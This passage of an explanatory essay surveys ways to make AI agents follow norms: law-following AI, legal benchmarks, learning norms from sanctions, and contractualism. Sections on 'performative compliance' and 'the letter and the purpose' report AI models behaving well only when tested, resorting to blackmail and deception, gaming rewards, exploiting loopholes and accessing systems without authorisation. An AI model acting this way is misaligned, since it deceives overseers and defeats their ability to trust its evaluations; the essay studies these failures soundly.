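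This proposal is more modest than a hard constraint covering all of the law. It gives much more weight to murder and constitutional rights than to jaywalking, and it leaves open letting an agent take some legal risk. An agent that refused every act with any chance of being illegal could do very little. But small risks add up, since an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, each with a 1% chance of being illegal, could break the law ten times a day on average.

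### Duties without rights

The law does not currently treat AI systems as able to owe legal duties. Legislatures could change this by making them legal persons, as companies are, but legal persons also have rights. O'Keefe and colleagues propose a more limited status, the "legal actor". The law would attribute an AI agent's acts to the agent itself and impose duties on it, without giving it any rights.

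The law already protects young children and future generations while imposing few or no duties on them, because they cannot adjust their conduct to legal reasons. An AI agent can do this to some extent. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if it could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, requiring it to do so would seem reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that slavery is the historical precedent for duties without rights. They reject it as a model and leave open whether some AI systems might one day deserve legal protection.

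Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, offers less troubling precedents. In Spain, pension funds and the communities of owners in apartment blocks are not legal persons, yet they have tax numbers and may hold assets, and people can sue them in their own name. An authorised unit trust, a kind of British investment fund, is similar, and it needs the financial regulator's approval before it can operate. An AI agent with its own fund could pay damages from it and lose its licence after repeated breaches. These cases show that a court can make an entity pay without treating it as a legal person. They are weaker evidence that such an entity can follow a duty, because human managers and trustees act for a fund.

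Designers may not need to wait for any of this. Kolt and colleagues note that designers can build an agent to follow the rules that would bind a human in its place, whether or not those rules bind the agent. Recent statutes in California and New York make a similar comparison when they list, among other risks, a model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

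### Crimes that depend on intent

Many offences depend on what the offender intended or knew, and many lawyers and philosophers doubt that a machine intends anything. If they are right, an agent could never commit fraud, even if it cheated many people.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention may largely consist of a disposition to act to further some end, which a machine can have whether or not it has any experiences. They add that courts cannot see into human minds either, so courts infer intent from conduct and circumstances. With an agent, a court could consider the instructions it received, how its developer trained it, and the reasoning it wrote out before acting, although models do not always write down what drove their choice. A court might also presume that an agent "knows" whatever its user typed into it.

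They also suggest leaving out the mental element. One American model offence is making a false or misleading written statement to obtain property. The rule for an agent could be to make no such statements, except where a reasonable person with the same information would not have foreseen the harm.

This works well for false statements, which do harm whatever the speaker intended, but less well for acts that are harmless in themselves. Ordering a ladder is innocent unless the buyer plans a burglary, so a rule without the mental element would have to forbid all ladder orders or allow all of them. In such cases the agent needs some view of its principal's purpose, a kind of question about a human mind that is familiar to courts.

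### Three uses of law

Kolt and colleagues divide the field of legal alignment into three "pathways". Law-following AI belongs to the first, which takes the content of legal rules as the standard for a system's behaviour. If the minibus company had a software agent that sold tickets and wrote advertisements, the agent on this pathway would make no false claims about journey times, because a human employee may not make them.

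Someone must still decide which areas of law the agent should follow, which jurisdiction's law counts, and how certain its compliance must be. A low measured rate of breaches may be enough for the ticket agent, but the company might want a formal proof that the minibus's brakes comply.

The second pathway uses lawyers' methods of interpretation, which can also be useful for texts that are not law. A textualist judge follows the words of a rule closely, while a purposivist considers what the rule is for. Others reason from earlier cases, and some researchers are building collections of past decisions so that AI systems can do the same. Kolt and colleagues do not choose among these methods, and they say that current systems cannot make the harder moral judgements that some of the methods require.

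The third pathway uses legal concepts to design AI systems that are reliable and can cooperate with people and each other. Agency law, for example, has long dealt with what someone acting for another person may do without asking. A designer could use those rules to decide when the ticket agent may offer a refund by itself.

### Where the text goes in

Law can influence a language model's behaviour at several points. During training, people or other models score its answers against written principles, and the developer adjusts the model to favour answers that score well. Anthropic calls its document of principles a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a Model Spec.

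O'Keefe and colleagues report that in its 2023 constitution, Anthropic told its model to choose the response "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". In its February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to comply with applicable laws and not to produce illegal content or take illegal actions. Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026.

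The two older wordings differ in structure as well as tone. Anthropic's compares responses, so it still yields a choice when every option is illegal in some way, much as a rulebook yields the least bad route for a car. OpenAI's is written as a hard constraint. Neither includes the law itself, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training or look the law up.

Early tests suggested that giving models the text of the law would help. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks published in 2023, GPT-4 applied a given rule to a set of facts correctly 82.2% of the time, whereas models recalled the rules themselves correctly only 59.2% of the time. A company that deploys a model can put the text of a statute in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's request. It can also connect the model to a database of current law, which can be updated without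 retraining the model.

Finally, a filter can check the model's output or its next action and block it. This is closer to regimentation, because the check does not depend on the model's compliance.

### Two readings of one principle

A written principle guides a model only as far as readers agree on what it means. If a user asks the 2023 version of the model to help plan a birthday picnic where guests want to stay until ten, in a park that closes at sunset, a literal reader would call this planning an illegal activity. Another reader would say the principle obviously concerns serious wrongdoing, and would help. A model that switches between these readings will treat users with the same request differently.

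Courts have the same problem with statutes, and they have developed rules of thumb called canons of construction to deal with it. Under one canon, the words around an unclear word help determine its meaning. Since "illegal" appears alongside "fraudulent" and "manipulative", it probably refers more to dishonest or harmful conduct than to violations of park opening hours. A model instructed to always apply this canon would consistently help with the picnic.

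The other remedy is to rewrite the principle until its readers agree on what it means. "Do not help anyone commit an offence punishable by prison" would settle the picnic case. Kolt and colleagues suggest that canons could reduce ambiguity in AI constitutions, and they cite He and colleagues (2025), who work on both canons and the refinement of rules as ways to make readings more consistent. Consistency is useful, but consistent readings can still be wrong. The rewritten principle, for example, would let a model help with any fraud punishable only by a fine. Hart's warning about settling future cases without knowing what they involve applies to AI constitutions as much as to bylaws.

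The law will be unclear in some cases, even to a careful reader. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting the agent act on its own best reading, but worry that it might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it at scale. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide. This ties the agent to a human institution, but it does not help with the many rules on government conduct that hardly ever reach a court. The agent must also ignore any chance of winning by bribing the judge or hiding evidence, because a correct prediction of that outcome would not show what the law requires.

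### How often agents keep the law

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models acting as agents follow EU law when they carry out ordinary requests. Each model was placed in imaginary organisations in the European Union. None of the requests asked for anything illegal, but the model could carry out each one lawfully or unlawfully, depending on the values it entered into a software tool. A command to share customer records, for instance, might have a setting for removing names. The requests covered data protection, copyright, competition, consumer protection, discrimination and scientific misconduct. The researchers wrote 60 requests and used a model to expand them to 600. They compared the values each model entered with an answer key based on EU legislation.

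The best of the seven models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55.3% of trials, and the worst, Qwen3 14B, in 38.1%. Larger models did no better, and among the three Qwen models the smallest scored highest. The intervals are wide (46% to 65% for Gemini), so the ranking is not very informative.

The researchers also put the relevant EU articles in Gemini's system prompt, with an explicit instruction to comply, and this made a negligible difference. That counts against the view that a model mainly needs to be given the text, but they tried it on only one model, and the benchmark has weaknesses. In the worst category, models used the required tool in only about 30% of trials, and the researchers discarded the rest. Many settings also offered just a few fixed options, so a model that ignored the law would sometimes have complied by chance.

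*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested copyright law more closely. An agent had to choose a picture from a set of 200 photographs for a company's website, for a T-shirt or cap, or for a presentation to investors. Half the photographs came from the US National Park Service and were free for anyone to use, and the other half came from a commercial library and were under copyright. The researchers matched the photographs in subject and quality so that nobody could tell the two kinds apart by looking, but the agent had a tool for reading the copyright notice attached to each file.

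They tested 11 models under four versions of the request, with 240 runs for each combination of model, task and request. One version did not mention copyright, another reminded the agent to respect it, a third said the user was in a hurry, and the fourth said the user was in a hurry and did not care about licences. They also gave the tasks to 176 people without legal training. The figures below are the percentage of runs on the website task that ended with a copyrighted picture.

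| | No mention | Reminder | Hurry | Licences dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.7 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38.3 | 10.8 | 40.0 | 19.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.6 | 10.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.4 | 12.9 | 42.5 | 25.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 49.6 | 24.2 | 53.3 | 64.6 |

Half the pictures were under copyright, so an agent choosing at random would break the rule about 50% of the time. Without a reminder, Llama-4-Scout did no better than chance, and the best models did only somewhat better. People broke the rule about as often as the best models did.

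A reminder helped every model a great deal. It seems to have helped people even more, though each human figure is based on only about 15 people if each person did one task under one version of the request. Across the three tasks, roughly one person in 45 (about 2%) chose a copyrighted picture after a reminder, still well below the rate of about 11% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

The researchers also read 100 of the runs that ended in a violation. In about 45 of them, the agent never opened the copyright notice. In about 25, it read the notice and used the picture anyway, sometimes because it assumed a user who had put a file in the folder must have the rights to it, and sometimes because it had lost track of which files were restricted. In about 10, it recognised the problem and put the user's wishes first.

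Most of these agents could evidently apply the rule once they were prompted to check. That may explain why a short reminder worked here, while giving Gemini whole articles of EU law made little difference in the other benchmark. The reminder prompted the agent to look up a fact, and the fact settled the case. With a data protection article, the model still has to apply the text to a situation that nobody has labelled. This is only a guess, since the two studies used different models and tasks.

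The newest model in either study dates from December 2025. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5.5, and Google has announced Gemini 4 Argon, so the rates above may not describe current agents. But the problem has persisted as models have become more capable. In 2026, AI laboratories' agents entered real organisations' systems without authorisation.

### Where the law gives no answer, or a bad one

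No statute requires Well Street to close, so a minibus that followed the law perfectly could drive down it on every holy day. The law would require it to take reasonable care around the people walking to prayers, but would not keep it out. Kolt and colleagues accept this kind of limit and describe legal alignment as a lower bound that other methods can build on. That lower bound may be very low for communities whose most important rules are unwritten.

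Some laws are also unjust. The American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required federal marshals to seize people who had escaped from slavery and commanded bystanders to help. A machine built to obey every law of its time would have helped seize them. O'Keefe and colleagues say that legal acts can be immoral, and that the law sometimes compels people to support things they think wrong. They do not want the law to be an agent's only constraint or rule out moral reasoning. An agent that followed only a core of the law, such as the rules against murder, assault and fraud, would have had no duty to help the marshals. People may also need to keep the power to resist bad laws themselves.

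Their main argument for preferring law is about legitimacy. If developers decide what an agent will refuse to do, the values of a small and unusual group will govern everyone's machines. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and many people attributed this to the company's politics. In a republic, by contrast, elected representatives make the law, people largely agree on where to find it, and courts settle disputes about what it means, which no institution can do for ethics.

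This argument weakens once an agent follows only part of the law, because somebody has to choose which part. If the developer chooses, its values again influence what the agent does. A legislature could choose instead, which seems to be what O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind when they ask that the law itself require law-following agents. The argument is also much weaker where the legislature is not elected. Hernandez Delgado adds that even democratic law can lag behind social change and reflect the biases of dominant groups.

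### Compliance for the examiner

A more technical worry is that an agent may obey the law only while someone is checking, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". She cites experiments in which models recognised they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour to pass, and others in which agents resorted to blackmail and deception without being told to. On her account, O'Keefe and colleagues show why law would be a good target for alignment, but not that aligning a model to law is easier than aligning it to anything else. If developers cannot make a model reliably honest, they probably cannot make it reliably lawful either.

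O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current methods often fail and give no strong guarantee for more advanced agents. But their proposal to require a minimum evaluation score before deployment gives an agent that wants to be deployed a reason to behave well during the test, even if it would not do so afterwards.

In the copyright study, every proprietary model chose fewer copyrighted pictures when the user said not to worry about licences than when nobody mentioned copyright. For Claude 4.5 Opus on the website task, the violation rate fell from 38.3% to 19.6%. Hui and colleagues suggest that mentioning licences may have made the models more careful. The models might also have taken such an odd remark as a sign that they were being tested. The violation rates don't show which explanation is right, and an employer would want to know before letting the agent work unsupervised on the company's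 website.

Hernandez Delgado proposes a benchmark to detect agents whose compliance varies with the setting, training that makes lawful conduct part of how a model represents itself, and monitoring and limits on the agent after deployment. The monitoring and limits seem the most dependable, because they work without anyone knowing the agent's motives. The independent checker in Ghoroghi's office building would block an unsafe command whether the program that proposed it was sincere, mistaken or pretending to comply. It can do this because a temperature limit is easy to state. A checker for fraud would have to interpret the law, and might well be another language model with the same weaknesses.

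### The letter and the purpose

An agent might also follow the wording of a law but defeat its purpose. Suppose a rule bans vehicles from entering the lane near the station between eight and nine in the morning. The minibus could enter at 7:59 and drive up and down among the schoolchildren for an hour without breaking the rule. Hernandez Delgado expects this from any capable agent that treats the wording as its target, since such an agent will look for the nearest strategy the wording doesn't forbid. Alcaraz's norm avoidance is the same behaviour in a system with coded rules.

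The obvious remedy is to have the agent follow the law's purpose, but she argues that this takes moral and social reasoning, because the agent must judge what the rule was for and how much that matters. Relying on law was supposed to spare developers from putting contested values into a machine, but the machine would need such values to interpret the law.

This is partly right, but it may overstate the difficulty. To see that the lane rule protects children, an agent has to understand what the town council wanted, but it does not have to decide whether the council was right. Judges regularly interpret laws they dislike in this way, and an agent that predicted their rulings could draw on their published reasons. The method is least reliable where the lawmakers never settled on a single purpose, as in Hart's park.

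Reading for purpose also creates a new risk, because an agent can use it to excuse breaches as well as to expose evasions. On a school holiday the lane is empty, and an agent that considered only the rule's purpose might decide that the rule did not apply that day. It would sometimes be right, but it would always have an incentive to find such days, since each one shortens the trip.

A designer could guard against both failures by letting the agent act only when the law's words and purpose both allow it. The minibus would then stay out of the lane at 7:59 and on school holidays. But the agent would be stricter than most human readers, and would refuse to help Fuller's patriots put their truck in the park.

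## Learning norms from conduct and sanctions

Nobody wrote down the closure of Well Street, so a language model could not learn about it from the country's statutes. A driver new to the town could learn about it in an afternoon by standing at the corner. Other drivers slow down and go round by the market, and when one turns in, people on the pavement call out.

Gillian Hadfield, an economist who taught law for decades, thinks machines should learn norms in much the same way. In her talk *Alignment is social* (2025), she criticises the two usual methods, which are to collect people's preferences as data or to train a model on written principles. Both assume that norms are already stored in people's heads or on paper. Hadfield sees a norm as a pattern of behaviour that people maintain by judging the same acts wrong and responding to them. If everyone on Well Street stopped objecting to cars,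 the closure would be over, even if every resident still knew its hours.

Written constitutions also depend on people's behaviour. They have to include general phrases such as "due process", so courts must decide what the phrases cover, and a ruling has an effect only if officials and ordinary people act on it.

Hadfield developed the underlying theory with Barry Weingast. Unlike most accounts of norms, it focuses on why people punish rather than why they comply, since self-interested people will avoid whatever their neighbours reliably punish. Hadfield and Weingast concentrate on *third-party* punishment, in which someone acts on the group's shared view of what is wrong and is not just retaliating for a personal injury. It can be as mild as mockery or a refusal to do business. Why people do this is still an open question. They may enjoy punishing wrongdoers, or fear that others will punish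 them for letting a breach pass.

### What the contract leaves out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward a designer gives a machine with the contract an employer gives a worker. A *complete contingent contract* would specify what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation. Economists have accepted for decades that such a contract is usually impossible to write. For example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

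Some gaps in contracts exist because the parties failed to foresee a case, and others because covering a case would have cost too much. The parties may also omit a term because no court could verify whether it was met. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let a court fill it once they know more.

Rewards have gaps for similar reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a program for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game, and the program went round in circles hitting targets without finishing the race. The minibus's designers may not think of funeral processions, may think of street parties but not have time to program for them, and have no sensor that detects whether the driver behind feels obstructed.

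Improving the parts of a reward that are easy to measure can make a system behave worse overall. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 argument that a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to tie their pay to test results, because teachers paid by results put less effort into what the tests don't measure. If the minibus earns a large reward for punctuality and only a small, unreliable one for courtesy, the designers may need to reduce the reward for punctuality.

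Human contracts have all these gaps and still work reasonably well. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker on the same terms walks round it. She knows her employer could charge her for the breakage or dismiss her, other people would think badly of her, and she might feel ashamed. Courts and custom therefore add an *implied term* about vases to her contract.

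Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think programming in the implied terms is as impossible as writing a complete contract, because the terms vary so much with the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase. But the vase may be sacred, and the patients themselves may believe breaking it would anger the gods and make their recovery less likely.

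They would instead have the machine predict what the surrounding community would judge wrong, and count such a judgement as a loss. In the notation used earlier for penalties, a planner could maximise

$$V(a)-\lambda\,p(a),$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability that the community would class action $a$ as wrong. This is different from learning what individuals want. Most people on Well Street might privately find the closure a nuisance and still reproach anyone who broke it.

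### Detecting, attributing, adjusting

A 2026 research agenda on AI agents in the "democratic matrix", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines *normative competence* as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions accordingly.

Suppose the minibus drives down Well Street on a holy day and nobody says anything, but over the next month half its passengers from that street stop using it. Before the operator's software can adjust the route, it has to detect that this is a sanction and then attribute the loss to the holy-day trip rather than to the fare rise in the same week. Attribution is especially hard for a newcomer, because customs about how to punish also differ. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) calls these customs "metanorms" and notes that they vary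 substantially across societies. People in one town may stay silent to express the same disapproval that people elsewhere express by shouting.

A machine could be very good at learning norms from conduct and sanctions and still behave badly. A planner that only avoids sanctions would drive down Well Street at three in the morning on a holy day, when the street is empty, and would use the station lane once the wardens had gone off duty.

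The agenda therefore separates competence from *normative compliance*, which means keeping to the community's classifications even when a breach would probably go unpunished. It measures the shortfall as "sanction regret", the number of sanctionable acts, noticed or not, that an agent commits beyond those that occur when everyone follows the community's established pattern. The idea comes from Adam Smith, who thought a moral person imagines an impartial spectator and tries to avoid deserving blame, whether or not anyone would blame them.

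The formula above can express the same idea, because the planner subtracts the loss even when the street is empty. The planner uses the sanctions it has seen as evidence about the rule, and no longer as the penalty for breaking it.

### Twenty drivers and a reproach

The inference is probabilistic. Suppose the minibus arrives in town with no information about Well Street and assigns a 20% probability to the street being forbidden to vehicles that day. In its model, each passing driver turns into the street with probability 0.1 if it is allowed, and no driver who knows the town does so if it is forbidden.

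Twenty drivers then pass the corner and none turns in. If the street is forbidden, this was certain to happen. If it is allowed, the probability was $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the street is forbidden is now

$$\frac{0.2\times 1}{0.2\times 1+0.8\times 0.12}\approx 0.67.$$

Next, a stranger who has never heard of any rule turns into the street, and a resident reproaches her. Her turn gives the minibus no evidence about the rule, since she would have made it in either case. Suppose residents would reproach such a driver half the time if the street is forbidden, and one time in a hundred if it is allowed. The reproach is then 50 times more likely if the street is forbidden, which makes it stronger evidence than twenty drivers going the other way. It raises the odds that the street is forbidden from about 2 to 1 to about 103 to 1, a probability of 99%.

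The agenda describes the general problem similarly, as one in which an agent does not know which normative environment it is in. An environment consists of which acts the community classes as wrong, how people respond to a breach, and how everyone behaves as a result. The agent assigns a probability to each possible environment, updates these probabilities with what it observes, and chooses actions based on their expected payoff, including likely sanctions. It counts as competent if its average result over many possible communities is close to that of an agent that knew the rules from the start.

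### Whom the neighbours listen to

A system can learn the norms for common acts by watching which ones people reproach, but a driverless minibus may be the first the street has seen. Residents would then have to agree on whether the closure covers it, because there would be no rule if half of them shouted at it and the other half waved it through. Hadfield and Weingast call whatever settles such questions for a group a *classification institution*. It can be a court, a council of elders, or simply the way neighbours talk a matter over until they agree.

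An institution has this role only because people expect each other to follow it when they punish, so a newcomer has to find out which of several people claiming authority the others heed. The theory predicts that an institution needs features such as clarity, stability, generality and neutrality to keep people's support.

Sarkar, Blair and colleagues built a software agent for this task in *Normative Modules* (2024). The language model GPT-4 proposes actions, and an added component, the normative module, estimates whether the community and each institution would criticise them. The module weights each institution by how well its pronouncements match the community's criticism. Under the kind of rule the researchers used, an institution loses weight each time it is wrong. If each error halved the weight, an elder whom the neighbours ignored five times would keep about 3% of the original.

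They tested the module in Skymeadow, an imaginary farming village with up to five kinds of fruit. Chieftains announced which fruit to harvest, and the newcomer was told only to "be a good citizen". In the first experiment, the only chieftain called for apples, but the villagers picked something else and criticised anyone who obeyed. The agent with the module often obeyed the chieftain when only one villager was present. With five villagers, it almost completely stopped picking apples, while an agent without the module kept picking a high proportion of them. In the second experiment, there were several chieftains, and the villagers followed only the one who called for apples. The agent with the module picked at least 90% apples in every setting, while the agent without it often failed to settle on them, especially when there were few villagers.

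These results are encouraging, but the village was an easy test. The researchers had programmed the villagers to agree with each other, and their criticism was blunt, sometimes naming the chieftain whom the newcomer should have obeyed or ignored. Each setting had only three trials. The agents' talk was also only loosely connected to what anyone did. In one sample exchange, four agents complain that people are rushing to pick apples, half an hour after all four of them picked bananas. Hadfield has described her group's current work on such agents as fairly simple, consisting of prompts that tell the model to watch what people punish. Part of the gain may come just from telling a capable model what to pay attention to.

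### The use of rules that seem to have none

The Awá, a group of hunter-gatherers in Brazil, make arrows between 1.4 and 1.7 metres long with dark feathers, and keep them warm in smoke. On nine hunting trips that ethnographers recorded, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine, shooting most of the game with a shotgun. A machine that learned arrow-making only from what helps an arrow fly would skip the smoke and choose any feathers. But when one man makes his arrows 2.3 metres long with bright feathers, the others mock him and do not mix with him. Their mockery shows that smoking the arrows and using dark feathers are rules.

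Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, take this case from the ethnographers and call such rules *silly rules*, meaning that keeping them gives no direct material benefit to anyone else. They stress that the rules are not silly to the people who keep them. The Awá, for example, connect theirs with divinity and the spirits of ancestors. The closure of Well Street is partly silly in this sense, because it protects people walking in the road but applies just as strictly at three in the morning.

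They argue that groups have silly rules because the rules carry information. In their model, members of a group meet in pairs, and each meeting falls under one rule, with one member as the potential victim of a breach and the other as a bystander. Some members are punishers, who always punish breaches, and the rest never do. An outsider keeps the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 if the outsider keeps it and loses 1 if not. When the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses, but still sees whether the bystander was a punisher. Belonging to the group is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. Nobody knows the true share, and anyone may leave for good.

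Silly rules add meetings to the model without replacing any of the important ones. If nine rules in ten are silly, a member observes ten bystanders for every important meeting. But punishers lose a little in every meeting by showing that they are punishers.

The simulations used groups of 100, with 1,000 groups for each setting. In the first simulation, 60% of members were punishers and everyone was already fairly sure of it. Silly rules only did harm here. When punishers lost 0.02 per meeting, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, because a punisher lost 0.2 over ten meetings, as much as an important meeting is worth to a victim on average.

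The results changed when members were less certain of their estimates. They still guessed that 60% of bystanders would punish a breach, but they held that guess as if they had seen only two bystanders instead of fifty. Seeing one bystander ignore a breach then lowered the estimate to 40%, below the point where membership is worthwhile, whereas a confident member's estimate would have dropped only to 59%. When there were many silly rules that placed little burden on members, they soon saw enough other bystanders to correct the mistake. About 75% of the groups in which nine in ten rules were silly lasted 250 rounds, keeping around half their members on average. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When the true share of punishers had fallen to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was the right outcome because membership was no longer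 worthwhile.

This depends on the assumption that a punisher punishes every violation. A resident who scolds drivers on holy days may do nothing about a stolen bicycle, in which case the scolding is weak evidence of how safe bicycles are. The model also shows only that silly rules can help a group, not that groups have them for this reason.

Important rules should vary between places only for a reason, while silly ones can vary freely. A self-driving minibus that learns norms should therefore treat a change in holy-day customs as more likely in a new town than a change in the rule against hitting pedestrians. If it cannot keep every rule, it should give up the silly ones first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open what would happen if many machines ignored silly rules altogether. On their account, people might lose some of the evidence they use to judge whether their neighbours still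 uphold the important ones.

### A poisonous berry and a harmless one

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) looked for a related effect in agents that learn by trial and error. Groups of eight agents gathered berries of 24 colours in a simple computer game. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent gathered a poisonous berry, the value of its berries fell to 1 point each. The delay left the agent little chance of working out which berry was to blame.

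Agents could also fire a beam at each other, in which case the user lost 20 points and the target lost 35. Some groups had no taboo. In others, the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it appeared to the other agents in a different colour, and whoever hit it with the beam received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. A third set of groups had a second taboo, on a harmless berry, with the same consequences.

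The groups without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. The groups with one taboo learned to, but only after their members had become good at punishing. Those with two taboos ate more forbidden berries at first and fewer later, and they avoided the poison better throughout. Some groups with one taboo, but none with two, relapsed into punishing agents that had done nothing wrong. The researchers think the extra taboo gave the agents more practice at punishing and at being punished.

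The benefit to a group's total score was more limited. Every justified punishment lowered the group's total by 20 points, so the groups with two taboos scored higher only in the middle of training. When the researchers divided training into ten stages, the difference was statistically reliable in the third and fourth. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, a later version published in 2022, makes the stronger claim in its abstract that the second taboo improves overall returns, without limiting this to a stage of training.

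The game's software set which berries were taboo, marked offenders in a bright colour and rewarded agents for punishing them. The experiment is good evidence that an arbitrary rule can help learners acquire the habits of enforcing and following rules, but not that a machine could work out an unmarked custom like that of Well Street.

Köster and colleagues also give a reason to be careful about classing rules as silly. Some Latin American groups add a handful of ash to the pot when they cook maize, and most of their members can explain it only as tradition. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. A machine that classed adding ash as a silly rule and skipped it to save time could put people at risk of pellagra.

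### Habit or duty

The calculation for Well Street left out the possibility that drivers avoid the street because it is cobbled and slow, although nobody would mind if they used it. Suppose the minibus assigns a probability of 10% to this, still 20% to a ban, and 70% to the street being allowed and in ordinary use.

| Probability that the street is | At first | After 20 drivers pass | After the reproach |
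|---|---|---|---|
| forbidden | 20% | 52% | 98% |
| allowed and in use | 70% | 22% | 1% |
| allowed but avoided from habit | 10% | 26% | 1% |

Seeing more drivers pass would not settle whether they are following a ban or a habit, because both predict that everyone drives past. A ban would stay exactly twice as likely as a habit, so its probability could never rise above two-thirds. Only the reproach distinguishes the two, so a system trained purely to imitate drivers would never detect the difference. This is a good argument for Hadfield's emphasis on punishment.

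The psychology of punishment complicates learning norms from sanctions. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), much enforcement may be simple. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar, and unexpected events put them on edge, so someone who sees unusual behaviour may become unfriendly without having any rule in mind. A resident might scowl at the minibus because she has never seen a vehicle without a driver. A reply, *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* (2023), raises the question of where mere conformity ends and norms begin. Female fruit flies copy each other's choice of mates, which produces local traditions, but it seems odd to say the flies have norms.

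A spoken objection supports much stronger conclusions about a norm than a scowl does. "I do not like your behaviour" reports a feeling, whereas "your behaviour is inappropriate" appeals to a standard. If a resident tells a self-driving minibus "you can't drive here today", the minibus learns the rule and something about when it applies. A machine that gets only a scowl would do well to ask why.

### When the sanction is unjust

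Residents might also shout at some drivers because of who they are. If they shout at a quarter of all outsiders in streets that are open to everyone, the reproach in the example is only twice as likely in a forbidden street as in an open one, and it raises the probability that the street is forbidden from 67% to 80% instead of 99%. Worse, a machine might learn the prejudice as a rule and conclude that people from a certain district should not come to Well Street.

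A careful learner can partly guard against this by comparing cases and noticing when residents reproach one group of drivers but ignore others who do the same thing. It can also check a reproach against the classification institution, since an elder who confirms the closure may well deny that it applies only to certain people. Institutions also limit each other. The Knight agenda gives the example of American religious groups, which may shun members who dress immodestly but may not break federal law against discrimination.

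These replies fail where the prejudice is the official rule. In a segregated town, the neighbours, the police and the courts would all punish the same acts, and a perfectly competent machine would learn segregation. The absence of sanctions can also mislead it. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* (2022) explains that people follow a social norm only if others who matter to them follow it or approve of it, but that many regard moral norms as unconditional. If nobody punished assaults on an unpopular minority, a machine that learned only from sanctions would conclude that the town allowed them.

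The agenda avoids this conclusion because its goal is *democratic* order, in which the highest institution respects the equal worth of all and answers to the people it governs. It proposes new bodies in which, for example, democratically chosen juries would rule on doubtful cases and agents could look up the rulings as they worked. This seems a sensible safeguard, but the commitment to equal worth does not come from watching sanctions, so somebody has to supply it another way.

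Mistakes of this kind would matter more if machines also punished. The agenda calls for this, for instance by having machines refuse to deal with a supplier that ignores court orders, because a business that dealt mostly with machines would otherwise have less reason to obey the law. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes "implicit social scoring" among the patterns that might emerge from interacting agents in social welfare. One resident's unfair reproach could shut a person out of ordinary life if thousands of agents acted on it.

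### Breaches that nobody has seen

Some acts are so dangerous that people hardly ever commit them, so there are few sanctions to learn from. Suppose the town's hospital has a helicopter landing pad beside the road. Even if driving across it were allowed, only one driver in a thousand would have a reason to. Seeing twenty drivers pass it by would raise the minibus's estimate that crossing is forbidden from 20% to 20.3%. It would take about 2,100 drivers to reach the 67% that twenty gave for Well Street. The agenda recognises that if the only way to learn a rule is to break it and be punished, no agent can do as well as one that already knew the rule.

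Hadfield and her colleagues partly answer this by arguing that newcomers seldom have to learn this way. Communities have many rules and share much of their structure, so experience in one town helps in the next. A newcomer can also consult an institution before acting. The berry game gives this argument some support, because its taboo protected agents from a harm whose cause they never worked out themselves. But the game's designers knew which berry was poisonous, and no community has a taboo against a danger it has not yet discovered.

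A planner can also stay off the landing pad without high confidence that a rule exists. If driving across saves ten seconds and might kill someone, a 20% chance that it is forbidden is more than enough reason to go round. This works only if the planner already rates the harm as grave, which it cannot learn from reproaches if nobody has yet had reason to make any. For the few acts like this, it is safer to program in the rule before the machine's first trip.

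## Letting the people affected settle the rule

Somebody has to decide which rules a machine gets before its first trip. In the approaches described so far, an engineer, a legislature or whichever neighbours voiced reproaches made that decision, and any of them can ignore people who have to live with the result. A machine could learn a segregated town's rules from reproaches, but those rules would be much less likely to survive if the people they kept out also had to agree to them.

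*Contractualism* is a family of moral theories holding that a rule is right when the people it binds have agreed to it, or would agree to it under fair conditions. On this view, the minibus's specification is correct if the congregation, the shopkeepers, the passengers and everyone else it affects would accept it, even if each of them would have written it differently. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, value this approach because no party simply imposes its view on the others.

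### What the parties would settle for

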